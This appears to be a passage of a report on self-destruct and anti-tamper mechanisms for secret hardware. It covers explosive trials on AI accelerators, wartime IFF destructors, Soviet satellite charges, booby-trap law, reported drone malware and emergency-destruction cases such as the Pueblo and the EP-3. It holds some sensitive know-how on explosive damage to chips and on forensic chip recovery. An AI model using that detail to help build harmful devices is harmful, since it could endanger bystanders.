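A detonation sends a shock wave, a sudden jump in pressure, into whatever it touches. Silicon withstands squeezing well but is brittle and breaks easily when pulled. The shock squeezes the die, then reflects off the far side as a wave of tension, which opens cracks at tiny flaws. The wave crosses a die 0.7 millimetres thick in less than a tenth of a microsecond.

The cracks then take a few microseconds to spread. Zhao, Bardel and colleagues bent pieces of silicon until they snapped and filmed the cracks with a high-speed camera (*Velocity correlated crack front and surface marks in single crystalline silicon*, 2018). In 90 tests, the cracks travelled at 1,050 to 3,700 metres per second. At those speeds, a crack would cross a 25-millimetre-wide die in 7 to 24 microseconds. A blast starts many cracks at once, so the die would probably break sooner. The sensor is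 therefore probably the slowest part of the mechanism. The Anti-Tamper Radio prototype, for example, would have needed at least two seconds to detect a needle.

How suddenly the blast hits also affects the size of the pieces. According to *Dynamic Initiation and Propagation of Multiple Cracks in Brittle Materials*, faster loading produces smaller fragments, although physicists still disagree about parts of the explanation. In one long-standing model, each new crack relieves the tension around it, which prevents other cracks from opening nearby. That relief spreads through silicon at roughly 4 millimetres per microsecond, so the cracks may end up several millimetres apart if the tension takes a microsecond to build, but less than half a millimetre apart if it takes a tenth of that time.

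### How a chip survives

A chip breaks only if some parts of it move faster than others. A blast that pushes the whole chip at once may tear it off the board in one piece. The board is then useless, but the chip may still work.

Police laboratories often deal with this kind of damage. NIST notes that suspects smash, shoot, submerge and cook their phones, and that experts can often recover the evidence by reading the memory chips directly. *Forensic recovery via chip transplantation in samsung smartphones* (2025) explains that encryption has made this harder, because reading the memory chip alone now yields only scrambled data. Analysts therefore repair the phone or move its chips to a working board. Someone who captured an AI accelerator could try the same if a blast had only knocked it loose.

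A heat sink, the block of metal that cools a chip, can also shield it from an explosive. The metal absorbs energy as it dents and spreads the force over a wider area and a longer time, so the shock that reaches the die is weaker and less sudden. The die may then crack into a few large pieces or not at all. Heat sinks also hinder thermite, though for a different reason.

Large pieces matter most when the chip stores data or has a secret design. Besides setting the 2-millimetre limit, NSA's *Policy Manual 9-12* (2014) strongly recommends destroying solid-state devices in bulk. The current version, NSA's *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026), adds that staff should mix the debris. A blast inside one drone leaves pieces from only one chip, mostly in one place, so they are easier to match up. But the manual covers only routine disposal, not emergencies.

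### Charges in wartime identification sets

Allied forces put small charges in their IFF (identification friend or foe) sets during the Second World War. When a radar station sent out a radio challenge, the set in a friendly aircraft replied with a coded pulse. An enemy with a working set could have flown bombers past the defences by posing as an ally.

*General IFF Principles*, part of a wartime US Navy radar manual, describes the precautions. After each flight, crews removed the IFF set, which weighed about 30 pounds (14 kilograms), and locked it in a guarded vault. Every airborne set contained a "destructor", a charge meant to wreck the inside so completely that nobody could tell what it had been. The pilot could fire the charge by pressing two switches, and an impact switch would fire it in a crash even if the crew were dead.

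A rough landing could also set off the impact switch, so the crew had to disconnect it just before landing at their own base or on a carrier. According to the manual, the set's case contained the charge, so it could not hurt the pilot or set fire to the aircraft, but outside the case it could "spell doom" for a careless handler. The manual calls the charge an explosive but also says it was made of thermite, so heat may have done some of the damage.

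The pilot's switches caused accidents too. SOWP's *A New Self-Destruct Device in the Winchell Communications Center* (2023), a note by radio enthusiasts, quotes a memorabilia dealer's account that many pilots fired the charge by mistake when they first turned the set on, followed by a thud, a yell from the radio operator and a smell of burning insulation. This happened even though the switch was bright red and had two buttons that the pilot had to press together. Later units also had a thin safety wire. *Identification friend or foe* (2018) quotes a story from Jerry Proc, who writes about old military radios, with wording so similar that the two accounts probably share an origin. Neither gives a date or the number of accidents.

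The charges could not keep every detail of the system secret. By the time of the Navy manual, both the Germans and the Japanese had had some success in building airborne sets that answered Allied challenges. They could have learned much of what they needed by listening, since every IFF set broadcast its replies. The Allies used six reply codes and changed the valid one during the day, which made an imitation that gave only one kind of reply easier to spot. Ships also carried IFF, and *USS Cod* (Maloney, 2011) shows a destructor switch in that submarine's control room.

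A successor, the APX-6 of about 1950, is an early example of selective destruction. According to *APX-6 IFF Transponder*, its charges ruined the settings of a single radio assembly, the only classified part of the set. Those settings would have revealed the operating frequency, which then changed daily. Dave Trojan, quoted in *APX-6 IFF UNIT*, notes that the flight manual had instructions for pilots who destroyed the set in flight to report it after landing. The charges were evidently small enough for the aircraft to fly home.

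Trojan also mentions stories of technicians setting off the charges during maintenance, which meant replacing the whole unit. After an intact set was captured, the designers switched to fixed frequencies and relied on an added coding device, because the frequency was now a poor secret and a code was easier to change.

### The 2025 GPU trials

In August 2025, hardware developer Mehmet Sencan presented the most detailed public tests of explosives on AI hardware in *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a talk at the BSides Las Vegas security conference. Sencan was looking for the smallest charge that would reliably destroy a GPU with little damage to anything around it. He wanted to use existing industrial products because they are cheap and their makers have tested them for decades, while nanothermite devices need custom manufacturing.

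The target was the Nvidia P100, an AI accelerator from 2016. Licensed specialists from ACCX Research in California handled the explosives under federal, state and local permits. They ran eight tests.

| Recorded result | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| Die destroyed | 4 |
| Chip dislodged | 1 |
| Chip intact | 1 |
| No destruction | 1 |
| Unclear or ineffective | 1 |

In two of the four successes the chip was pulverised, and in a third it came loose and shattered. Sencan describes the fourth GPU only as destroyed.

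Six of the eight tests used two models of the kind of product that Sencan proposes. Each model destroyed the die once and failed twice, so the difference came from the coupling, meaning how much of the blast reached the die and how suddenly, and not from the explosive itself. The other two tests used different explosives, and both destroyed the die.

Sencan concludes that either model can reliably destroy the critical parts of a GPU when properly positioned. The tests show that such destruction is possible but provide little evidence of reliability, because only one appears to have used the arrangement he recommends. That test pulverised the GPU, but a method that worked only half the time would have an even chance of passing a single test. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a mechanism works at least 95 per cent of the time, an engineer would need 59 successes in a row.

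The P100 is also much simpler to destroy than a current accelerator. It has one die of about 610 square millimetres, while Nvidia's B200 has two with a combined area of about 1,600 square millimetres. A charge that shattered one of the B200's dies might leave the other intact. The B200 also produces about four times as much heat, so it uses a different cooling system, which changes how the explosive shock reaches the dies. Sencan gives no fragment sizes and describes no attempt to recover data or circuit layouts from the debris.

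The specialists set off each charge deliberately, with no intrusion sensor connected, so the tests covered only the firing step of a self-destruct mechanism. The tests provide no evidence about whether the mechanism would detect an intrusion or how often it would destroy an accelerator by mistake. Sencan lists combining the charge with tamper detection as future work.

### Is destruction a stronger guarantee than erasure?

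Sencan argues that physical destruction gives a stronger guarantee than zeroization. An adversary with enough time can photograph a chip's circuits, alter them, or extract secrets while the chip is running. Zeroization removes only the secrets it reaches, while pulverising the die leaves almost nothing to run, probe with a laser or copy. A manufacturer could also protect a chip on its way to a customer by sealing it in a package with a sensor and a charge.

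He is right that destruction can deny a captor more than erasure can. It can ruin keys burned permanently into a chip, which an erase command may be unable to remove, and it can make the hardware unusable. But the trials do not support calling destruction "stronger" in the sense of more likely to work. Half of them failed to destroy the die, while makers of security modules have for decades sold cards that erase their own keys. Destroying the accelerator also leaves a drive elsewhere in the server intact, whereas erasing a key can make that drive unreadable.

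Both methods also usually depend on the same sensors. Suppose the sensors detect 90 per cent of captures, erasure then works 99 per cent of the time, and a charge destroys the chip 95 per cent of the time. These figures are invented, and the example assumes that either method would protect the secrets.

| Method | Captures in which the secrets stay safe |
|---|---|
| Charge only | 85.5% |
| Erasure only | 89.1% |
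| Both | 89.96% |

If a chip already erases its secrets when its sensors detect an intrusion, adding an explosive charge protects those secrets in fewer than one more capture out of every 100, because neither method helps when the sensors miss the intrusion. The main reason to add a charge is to stop the captor from using the chip or studying its design.

Petrie and colleagues make a similar division in their flexHEG scheme. Its tamper response always erases the secrets, but permanently disabling the chip is optional. Sencan, who developed his proposal with flexHEG in mind, also includes erasure as one layer of protection and calls physical destruction the last line of defence.

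### A certified casing

Bare charges would require a data centre to have permits, special storage and trained handlers. Sencan instead proposes a sealed unit that combines the heat sink, backplate, case, sensors and charge around the protected chip. A manufacturer would build and certify the whole unit, which would contain the blast even if someone tampered with it. Customers could then ship and install it without a licence or special handling.

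Car airbags are an encouraging precedent. Many contain a small pyrotechnic charge, yet motorists need no explosives licence, because the manufacturer tests and certifies the finished module. But an airbag is idle for most of its life, while an accelerator's casing has to remove hundreds of watts of heat continuously. The casing also has to let the blast reach the chip while shielding everything else, and the openings for coolant and cables are weak points.

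Nobody has yet demonstrated such a casing. Sencan expects any design safe enough for an ordinary computer to pass the certification tests. That may be true, but making the design safe enough is the difficult part. He also calls the approach suitable for immediate deployment, which is hard to reconcile with the casing and sensor system not existing yet.

### Explosives compared with thermite

| | Explosives | Thermite |
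|---|---|---|
| Speed | Microseconds to break the die | 30 to 45 seconds for a standard grenade |
| Certainty | Destroyed the die in 4 of 8 GPU tests | No published accelerator tests |
| Storage life | Unproven beside a hot chip | Unproven beside a hot chip |
| Certification | Must contain blast and fragments | Must contain fire and molten metal |

Speed matters most when a captor is already opening the casing. A thermite grenade burns for half a minute, during which the captor could pull out a chip or cool it, but he could not react to an explosion. Speed matters much less when the staff of a communications post have several minutes' warning. Nanothermite is slower than an explosive but faster than a thermite grenade, taking less than 10 milliseconds to destroy a small chip.

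Neither explosives nor thermite is certain to destroy an accelerator. A chip may still work after an explosion if too little of the blast's force reaches it. Thermite may lose so much heat to the cooler that the chip is scorched but still readable. Thermite has the better record on bulky equipment such as cipher machines, because it can keep melting parts for a minute or more, while an explosion does all its damage at once.

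Storage life is the least studied of the four. Bulk thermite is hard to ignite by accident, and its ingredients keep well if kept dry. Sencan points out that the explosive products he tested already work in hot, harsh industrial conditions, but those jobs may last only hours or days, while an accelerator may run at 70 °C for five years. Heat can slowly weaken an energetic material or make it more dangerous. Carmakers had to recall tens of millions of Takata airbags because years of heat and humidity had degraded the propellant, and some inflators burst when they fired. A maker of self-destructing accelerators would need to age many units in an oven and then fire them.

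Certification would be expensive for both thermite and explosives. Thermite produces less of a blast, but a casing that contained the molten iron would still have to stop the fire from spreading. The wartime US Navy refused to take that risk aboard ship. Explosives add rules on storage, transport and licensing to the kind of cost and delay that ended the NSA's LOPPER project. An owner who only needs to stop a captor from using an accelerator would probably find it easier to get approval for antifuses or a voltage surge, since neither needs an explosive or a fire.

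## Harm to people, nearby equipment and surroundings

A self-destruct mechanism that can break a chip or melt a cipher machine can also hurt anyone beside it. For most of the mechanism's life, that person will be on the owner's side, such as a pilot or a technician in a server hall. After the hardware is captured or lost, the person may be an enemy engineer or a child who has found a crashed drone. Erasing a key endangers none of these people, so the harms below come mainly from mechanisms that burn or explode.

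### Crews and maintainers

Even very rare false firings add up across a large fleet. If an army has 10,000 devices and each fires by mistake once in 1,000 years on average, there will be about ten false firings a year. If someone is within a device's harmful range 5 per cent of the time, a false firing will endanger someone about once every two years.

The real figure would probably be higher, because people set these mechanisms off by handling them, as pilots and technicians reportedly did with the IFF charges. The surviving accounts don't include a count of injuries.

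Ejection seats also keep explosive charges beside a crew for years, and their accidents are better documented. In November 2011 Sean Cunningham, a pilot in the Royal Air Force's Red Arrows display team, was sitting in his parked jet when the seat fired and killed him. Its firing handle was in an unsafe position, but the safety pin still fitted, so the seat looked safe. A self-destruct mechanism with a misleading "safe" indicator could similarly kill a mechanic. The wartime practice of removing the whole IFF set from the aircraft after a flight was laborious, but it didn't depend on anyone reading an indicator correctly.

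### Fire and fumes

Fire is especially dangerous where people can't get away from it. In September 2010 a cargo of lithium batteries caught fire aboard a UPS freighter that had just left Dubai. Smoke filled the cockpit until the pilots could not see their instruments, and the aircraft crashed less than half an hour after the first fire warning, killing both pilots. A thermite device might damage an aircraft faster, because the standard grenade can burn through 13 millimetres of steel and an aircraft's skin is typically a few millimetres of aluminium or less.

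Fumes from even a small fire can be deadly. If burning circuit boards and cables released 100 grams of carbon monoxide into a 50-cubic-metre ship's compartment and the gas mixed evenly, its concentration would be about 1,700 parts per million. The level listed in American workplace guidance as immediately dangerous to life or health is 1,200. Burning plastics can also give off hydrogen chloride and hydrogen cyanide, so the crew would need breathing equipment or a quick way out.

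Many server halls fight fires by flooding the room with a gas that lowers the oxygen level. The gas would not stop thermite from burning, because thermite contains its own oxygen, but it might keep the fire from spreading. A fire that spreads can damage far more than the equipment the owner wanted to destroy. In September 2025 a battery fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon shut down more than 600 government systems and destroyed a storage system holding 858 terabytes of civil servants' files.

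### Neighbouring equipment

The noise of an explosion inside a server can damage hard drives in other machines. In September 2016 the bank ING tested the fire-suppression system at its data centre in Bucharest. The noise of the gas being released apparently damaged dozens of hard drives, and customers could not pay by card or use cash machines for about ten hours. Hard drives are vulnerable because their heads fly a few nanometres above a spinning disk. Solid-state drives would be much less sensitive to noise because they have no moving parts.

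Fragments are a more obvious danger. Under American military safety rules, a fragment is hazardous to people if it carries at least 79 joules, and a 2-gram piece of metal moving at 300 metres per second carries 90. Much less energy would ruin a circuit board in the next slot. In one of the 2025 GPU trials, the blast that pulverised the chip also dented its heat sink. In a liquid-cooled rack, a split cooling plate could leak onto the machines below, so a blast contained within one server might still disable several.

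### Transport and storage

The United Nations' rules for transporting dangerous goods classify explosives by what happens when they go off. The only explosives that passenger aircraft may carry are those in Division 1.4S, which have no dangerous effects outside the package if they fire accidentally. Many airbag modules can travel as miscellaneous dangerous goods instead of explosives because their makers have shown by testing that they qualify. A self-destructing accelerator would have to pass similar tests before its owner could ship it like other computer hardware.

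In storage, the hazard depends on how many devices could explode together. Safety rules commonly set the distance between an explosives store and other buildings by a formula of the form

distance = constant × (mass of explosive)<sup>1/3</sup>.

A thousand devices that could all detonate together would therefore need about ten times the safety distance of a single one. If each casing stops its own blast from setting off the next device, the distance for one is enough. Transport tests also check this, by setting off one item in a stack and by putting packages on a bonfire.

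Disposing of the devices could also be dangerous. BSides Las Vegas lists disposal among the procedures that users of exploding GPUs would need. Data centres often sell or recycle old accelerators after a few years, and a recycler who didn't know about the explosive charge might shred one.

### People who find the device later

A mechanism that fails to fire can remain dangerous after its owner has lost track of it. Civilians often reach wreckage before specialists do, and the video of the downed LUCAS in Iraq shows people standing around it.

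Self-destruct mechanisms can fail far more often in the field than in tests. Israel's M85, a small bomb that an artillery shell scatters in large numbers, has a self-destruct fuze meant to detonate it if it does not explode on impact. Tests had suggested that roughly 1 per cent would fail, but specialists who examined the ground after the 2006 war in Lebanon put the figure nearer 10 per cent. The fuze is meant to protect civilians rather than secrets, but a self-destruct charge in a drone would also have to work after a hard landing in mud or rubble.

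### The Soviet reconnaissance satellites

The Soviet Union put explosive charges in reconnaissance satellites so that no other country could recover them. Early models photographed the ground on film and returned it to Earth in a capsule with a heat shield. If something went wrong, the capsule could come down in another country, and the heat shield would protect the film and camera inside.

The earliest deliberate explosion in *History of On-orbit Satellite Fragmentations, 16th Edition* (Anz-Meador, Opiela and Liou, 2022), NASA's record of satellite breakups, is that of Cosmos 50, launched on 28 October 1964. A malfunction prevented the satellite from landing in the Soviet Union, and an explosive charge destroyed it on 5 November, the day it was due back. Trackers catalogued 96 pieces. A week later a probable fragment landed in Malawi, and Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment published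 an examination of it the following year. The charge may have kept the satellite's film out of foreign hands, but it left metal falling where nobody could warn the people below.

The next explosion, of Cosmos 57 in February 1965, was a false firing. The spacecraft was an uncrewed test for Voskhod 2, which carried two cosmonauts a month later. A little more than two hours after launch, the on-board command system processed instructions from the ground incorrectly and set off the self-destruct charge. The explosion left 167 catalogued pieces of debris. A similar charge on Voskhod 2 would have exposed the cosmonauts to the same error.

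Anz-Meador and colleagues count 52 deliberate explosions of spacecraft, excluding rocket stages and deliberate collisions. All 52 were Soviet or Russian, and the last was in November 2006. Some ended a weapons test or a completed mission and were not meant to prevent recovery. The table gives totals by type of spacecraft.

| Spacecraft | Number | Pieces catalogued | Still in orbit, May 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
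| Imaging satellites in low orbits | 22 | 956 | 0 |
| Early-warning satellites in long elliptical orbits | 18 | 192 | 148 |
| Anti-satellite weapons | 9 | 726 | 284 |
| Other test craft | 3 | 260 | 0 |
| Total | 52 | 2,134 | 432 |

The imaging satellites flew below about 420 kilometres, where thin air slows debris until it falls and mostly burns up, so none of their 956 catalogued pieces is still in orbit. The early-warning satellites flew much higher for most of each orbit, and 148 of their 192 catalogued pieces remain. The count of 192 is probably too low, because radars have trouble detecting debris in those orbits.

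The low-orbit counts are incomplete too. In 1987, a single radar detected 846 fragments of Cosmos 1813 as the debris passed over it, but only 195 entered the catalogue. Many pieces fell before anyone could identify them, and the catalogue generally omits anything in low orbit smaller than about 10 centimetres. A 1-gram fragment that hits a spacecraft at 10 kilometres per second carries 50 kilojoules of kinetic energy, as much as a one-tonne car at 36 kilometres an hour. The Soviet space station Mir was already in orbit at a similar height to the debris.

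Even so, the reconnaissance satellites did little lasting harm to the space around Earth. In 2007 China destroyed one weather satellite at about 850 kilometres. Trackers have catalogued 3,532 pieces from it, of which 2,837 were still in orbit in May 2022. All 52 deliberate explosions together produced fewer catalogued pieces. The height of an explosion can therefore matter more than the number of satellites destroyed.

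### The law of booby-traps

A charge that explodes when a captor opens a device closely resembles a booby-trap. The main treaty on booby-traps is the 1996 Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Russia, Ukraine, Israel and the United States are among its parties. The protocol defines a booby-trap as a device or material that is "designed, constructed or adapted to kill or injure" and works unexpectedly when a person disturbs or approaches an apparently harmless object or does something apparently safe.

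The protocol allows booby-traps but prohibits attaching them to certain things, including the wounded and dead, medical equipment, food and children's toys. In towns where no ground fighting is taking place or about to begin, it allows them only if they are on or close to a military objective or the user protects civilians, for instance with fences or warnings. Users must record where they put booby-traps and clear them after the fighting ends. Customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty, also forbids booby-traps associated with objects likely to attract civilians.

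Article 7(2) separately bans booby-traps "in the form of apparently harmless portable objects" that are specifically designed and constructed to contain explosives. Gary Pattison, a Canadian military lawyer, argues in *Booby-traps and “Apparently Harmless” Portable Objects* (Articles of War, 2025) that the ban covers imitations of civilian objects but not military equipment. The British drafters of a 1976 version were worried about exploding fountain pens and cameras, and they expressly exempted military equipment and supplies. The exemption later disappeared from the text, but Pattison sees no sign that states meant to widen the ban. American, British, New Zealand and Danish military manuals describe the ban in similar terms.

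On that reading, a charge inside a military radio falls outside Article 7(2), though the other rules still apply. An AI accelerator is a harder case because armies and civilian companies use the same Nvidia hardware, and an accelerator that leaves the factory with a charge inside is a portable object built to contain explosives. Pattison says such cases depend on the facts and circumstances, and notes that a delegate in 1974 foresaw trouble with objects "not exclusively used by civilians".

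### Is the charge aimed at equipment or at a person?

This matters only if the protocol covers the charge. The owner can argue that the charge is not a booby-trap because its purpose is to destroy a chip, and it would work just as well if a robot opened the casing in an empty room. The definition refers to what a device is designed to do, so this argument would be reasonable if the designer used no more force than was needed to destroy the chip.

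The charge fires when a person opens the casing, so the designer knows that someone's hands and eyes will usually be close to it. In *Tripwires to Trojans* (Articles of War, 2025), an article about malicious software, the legal scholar Samuel White argues that killing or injuring in international law includes direct and foreseeable effects. If he is right, harm to that person could count even if the chip is the stated target. But White also writes that a harmless-looking object "needs to aim to kill or injure", which is a stricter test than foreseeability.

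The casing is probably the best evidence of a charge's purpose. If it contains the blast and fragments, opening the device destroys only the chip, and the owner can convincingly argue that the charge is meant to do nothing more. Injury starts to look like part of the purpose if the designer could have contained the blast but let it reach the captor. A court might still disagree, because the treaty does not mention anti-tamper charges.

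The trigger can also change the legal category. The protocol's separate class of "other devices" covers hand-placed munitions meant to "kill, injure or damage" and set off manually, by remote control or by a timer. Munitions meant only to damage equipment meet that definition. A timed or radio-controlled charge might therefore fall under the protocol even if a similar charge with an intrusion trigger did not, though it is debatable whether a charge installed in a factory counts as placed by hand.

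### Malware in captured drones

A poison pill can also attack the captor's computer. In 2025 several outlets reported that Ukraine was putting malware in its FPV drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. Russian troops had been recovering drones downed by electronic jamming and reprogramming them for their own use.

dev.ua's *Russians complained that captured Ukrainian FPV drones contain computer viruses* describes three versions. One burns out the USB port of a computer connected to the drone. Another infects a chip in the drone and blocks any attempt to reprogram it. The third stays hidden until the Russians fly the drone, then lets the Ukrainians take control of it or find the operator and the workshop.

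The evidence for these claims is weak. dev.ua relies on a Telegram channel run by a Russian project that trains drone operators, and on a pro-Ukrainian X user who monitors such channels. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025) relays an article by Vikram Mittal, who drew on a video in a Reddit post. i-HLS, a security news site, reports only that Russian soldiers "purportedly" filmed the video. None of these reports includes a malware sample or a laboratory analysis, and they may all come from the same few Russian accounts.

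Some of the three versions are more plausible than others. Locking a chip against reprogramming is ordinary engineering, and a drone that transmits video already gives off a signal that others can track. Burning out a port is harder to explain, because software alone can seldom do it. The drone may have contained an extra circuit, or the Russians may have mistaken a driver fault for sabotage. The rumour itself could be useful to Ukraine, since the Russian project was telling operators to check each drone with a USB analyser before connecting it to a computer, and to disable the computer's other ports first.

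Malware that only ruins a port would not meet the protocol's definition of a booby-trap, because it injures nobody. It would seem to meet the broader definition of a "cyber booby-trap" that White proposes, which includes foreseeable harm to property. Malware that reveals an operator's position could get the operator killed, but the death would come from a later attack on someone who is already a lawful target. The greater danger to civilians is malware that spreads, because unlike an explosive charge in a drone, it could travel from a workshop's laptop to a hospital.

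### Reducing the harm

Containment helps with nearly all of these harms. The casing planned after the 2025 GPU trials would protect technicians, adjacent servers and anyone who later finds the device. But a casing that holds a blast on a test bench may fail if fire has weakened it or a captor has cut half of it away, so it needs testing in those conditions too. It also adds weight, which is a bigger problem for a small drone than for a server rack.

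A warning mark is much cheaper. It tells a mechanic or a passer-by to keep away, and it weakens the claim that the object is "apparently harmless". It also warns the captor, but a well-equipped laboratory would probably X-ray the device anyway, so the owner may lose little by marking it. The mark should include a symbol, since a finder may not know the owner's language, and it must survive a crash and a fire.

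Making the charge inert after a set time protects people who find it months later. Amended Protocol II already requires this for all anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter. At least 90 per cent of the mines must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that makes it inoperable, for instance when a battery runs down, so that no more than 1 in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. If 10 per cent fail to destroy themselves, the backup can fail in only 1 per cent of those (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001).

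A captor could wait for the same deadline and then open the device safely. This risk may be acceptable for a radio whose keys expire within days, but not for a secret design that will still be valuable in ten years. A dead battery leaves the explosive in place, and someone could still burn it or remove it, so the device could still harm whoever finds it.

White suggests similar precautions for malicious code. The code could check that it has reached the intended machine, limit how fast it spreads and switch itself off when the operation ends. The state that released it should also keep enough technical detail to help clean up infected computers after the war.

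Electrical methods such as antifuses and voltage surges avoid most of these problems. PARC's stressed glass also contains no explosive, but it scatters splinters, so a technician working near it would need eye protection.

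## Destroying a whole aircraft, ship or vehicle

Few aircraft, ships or vehicles carry a self-destruct mechanism that can destroy the whole machine. When an enemy is about to capture one, the owner must rely on the crew, a demolition team or an air strike. The crew can start at once and know where the secrets are, but they may have only hand tools. A demolition team has better equipment but must reach the machine and get away. An air strike needs nobody on the ground, but a pilot cannot aim at a particular circuit board, and a government may not want to bomb the country where the wreck lies.

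Neither explosives nor fire can easily destroy a whole aircraft, ship or vehicle. A blast weakens quickly with distance, so an explosion that shreds a cockpit may barely damage the tail. Burning aviation fuel can reach roughly 1,000 °C, hot enough to melt a fuselage's aluminium but not the steel, titanium and nickel alloys in engines, landing gear and rotor shafts. An aircraft fire therefore tends to leave ash and resolidified aluminium around a few solid parts that an expert can recognise.

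### What to destroy first

Emergency-destruction plans rank the contents of a machine or post for destruction, because there may not be time to destroy everything. Encryption keys usually come first because they are small and quick to destroy, and an enemy who has them may be able to read messages at once. Bulky equipment comes much later, even if it cost far more.

A sensible order for destroying equipment depends on how much harm each minute of work prevents. Suppose one crew member on a reconnaissance aircraft has the tasks below. The times and points are invented, and the points represent the harm that capture would do.

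| Task | Minutes | Harm prevented | Harm prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase loaded keys | 0.5 | 30 | 60 |
| Destroy printed keys | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| Destroy data drives | 8 | 24 | 3 |
| Shred manuals | 30 | 15 | 0.5 |
| Smash receivers | 20 | 6 | 0.3 |

Working down the table for ten and a half minutes prevents 74 of the 95 points of harm, compared with about 5 for spending the same time on the manuals.

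To draw up such a list, the planner needs realistic times, and the best way to get them is to practise. A drill also shows whether the tools work and whether people remember the list when they are frightened, which the code-room staff at Hengyang in 1944 did not. Afterwards, the owner can use an up-to-date inventory to work out what to assume the enemy has.

American rules for cipher material also distinguish precautionary destruction, which staff carry out while capture is only possible, from complete destruction, which follows when capture looks likely. Starting early saves minutes later, but a commander who burns the codebooks after every scare will soon be unable to communicate, so commanders are strongly tempted to wait.

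### The Pueblo and the EP-3

The crew of the *Pueblo*, the American intelligence ship that North Korea captured in 1968, waited too long to start destroying material. A North Korean vessel approached at about noon on 23 January, and North Korean forces boarded the ship roughly two and a half hours later. But ships on such missions expected harassment, and the crew began destroying material in earnest only when the North Koreans opened fire, about an hour before the boarding.

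An hour was far too short to destroy the hundreds of pounds of classified paper on board. The shredder and incinerator were slow, so men lit fires in wastebaskets and attacked the electronics by hand. Gunfire killed one sailor, Duane Hodges, while he was helping. The captain, Lloyd Bucher, had asked before the voyage for a faster way to destroy the equipment but didn't get one. Sinking the ship would also have been slow and would have put more than 80 people into a winter sea.

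North Korea kept the ship, which is now a museum exhibit in Pyongyang, along with most of the documents and several cipher machines that were intact or repairable. The usual remedy for a lost cipher machine is to change the keys, since the machine alone should not be enough to read messages. That remedy failed because John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer, had begun selling keys to the Soviet Union in late 1967. The Soviets probably also got access to the captured machines, and with both they could read American naval traffic.

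The crew of an American EP-3, a Navy aircraft that intercepts radio and radar signals, had even less time. The plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan on 1 April 2001, and the fighter's pilot, Wang Wei, died. The EP-3 fell thousands of feet before its pilot regained control, and it landed at a Chinese airfield about 26 minutes after the collision. The 24 people aboard kept destroying sensitive material for about another 15 minutes while Chinese soldiers waited outside.

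They threw papers out of a hatch, swung an axe at equipment and poured coffee into computers. Their use of coffee shows how little they had prepared. Liquid may short-circuit a disk drive's electronics, but the data stays on the magnetic platters, and a laboratory can often fit new electronics to read it.

The Navy and the NSA finished a joint damage assessment that July, which later became public. Their investigators concluded that the Chinese had probably obtained cryptographic key material, documents and computers with software for processing intercepted signals, but they did not regard the damage as catastrophic. They put much of the blame on poor training and lack of practice in emergency destruction. That seems fair, since a crew can hardly work out what to destroy first while in a damaged aircraft over the sea.

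The crew did not try to wreck the aircraft itself, and could hardly have done so while they were all inside it, but most of what mattered was in the papers and electronics. China took the aircraft apart and returned it in pieces in July, and the Navy repaired it and flew it again.

### Abbottabad and the RQ-170

The shape and skin of an aircraft can also be secret. When American special forces raided Osama bin Laden's compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, on 2 May 2011, one of their helicopters crashed inside the walls. It was a Black Hawk whose modifications apparently made it quieter and harder to detect by radar. The public had not known this version existed.

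The raid lasted about 40 minutes, during which the troops had to fight, search the house and destroy the helicopter. According to Nicholas Schmidle in *The New Yorker*, the pilot first destroyed selected parts, smashing the instrument panel and radio with a hammer, and then a demolition team blew up the whole aircraft.

The explosion and fire destroyed most of the fuselage, but the tail, which had landed across the compound wall, survived almost whole. Photographs of its unusual rotor cover and smooth, angled surfaces appeared online within hours. Pakistan returned the tail about three weeks later. In August 2011 the *Financial Times* reported that Pakistan had first let Chinese engineers photograph it and take samples of its skin. Both governments denied this. If the report was right, China gained access to part of the design even though the demolition protected the electronics.

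In December 2011, Iran displayed a nearly complete RQ-170, an American stealth surveillance drone. The Aviationist (2026) calls it the most famous example of Iran showing off captured technology. Iran says it brought the drone down through cyberwarfare, while American officials blamed a malfunction. The drone had no crew aboard to destroy its equipment, and if it had a self-destruct mechanism, the mechanism evidently did not work.

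The United States had days to act, unlike the crews of the *Pueblo* and the EP-3. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials considered sending a team to recover or blow up the drone, or bombing it from the air, but decided against all three because Iran might treat the mission as an act of war. Iran later unveiled drones that closely resembled the RQ-170, and Israel shot one down in February 2018. The resemblance shows that Iranian engineers learned the RQ-170's shape, but not that they could reproduce its radar-absorbing materials or sensors.

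### Taking the secrets away first

In August 2025 an American team reached another drone and destroyed it before anyone else could exploit it. White (2026), in *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East*, reports that a damaged wire cut off the fuel to an MQ-9 Reaper, a $23 million surveillance and attack drone. Its crew, flying it from South Dakota, glided it for nearly ten minutes before a forced landing that buckled the landing gear. According to the Air Force's accident report, which White quotes, American forces recovered the sensitive equipment and demolished the rest on site.

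The Air Force has not published the country, the method of demolition or how much time the team had. The landing must have helped, because equipment is easier to find and unbolt in a drone with bent landing gear than in one that has hit the ground at speed. Removing a computer also solves the confirmation problem better than blowing it up, because the owner has it back and knows exactly what happened to it.

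Removing machines is harder when there are many of them. Before the last American troops left Kabul airport in August 2021, they disabled 73 aircraft, about 70 armoured trucks and 27 lighter vehicles without blowing them up. They had days to do this, but they had to keep some equipment, such as the guns that shot down incoming rockets, working until almost the last moment. General Kenneth McKenzie, who then led Central Command, said the aircraft would never fly again. The Taliban have since got some abandoned aircraft flying, though it is unclear whether any were among the 73.

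A team cannot collect every drone lost in a war. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) cites a report that the United States had lost at least 45 Reapers in operations against Iran by mid-August. According to The Aviationist, American forces bomb downed aircraft where they can if sensitive equipment may have survived, and they probably did so in Iran.

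### Six aircraft destroyed inside Iran

The largest recent case of deliberate destruction came during that war. On 3 April 2026 Iranian forces shot down an F-15E fighter. Rescuers picked up the pilot within hours, but the other crew member, a weapons officer, hid in the mountains for about two days. To fetch him, two MC-130Js landed on farmland south of Isfahan, about 200 miles (320 kilometres) from the coast. These four-engined transports, which carry special forces to rough airstrips, brought roughly 100 troops and several Little Birds, helicopters small enough to fit in the hold.

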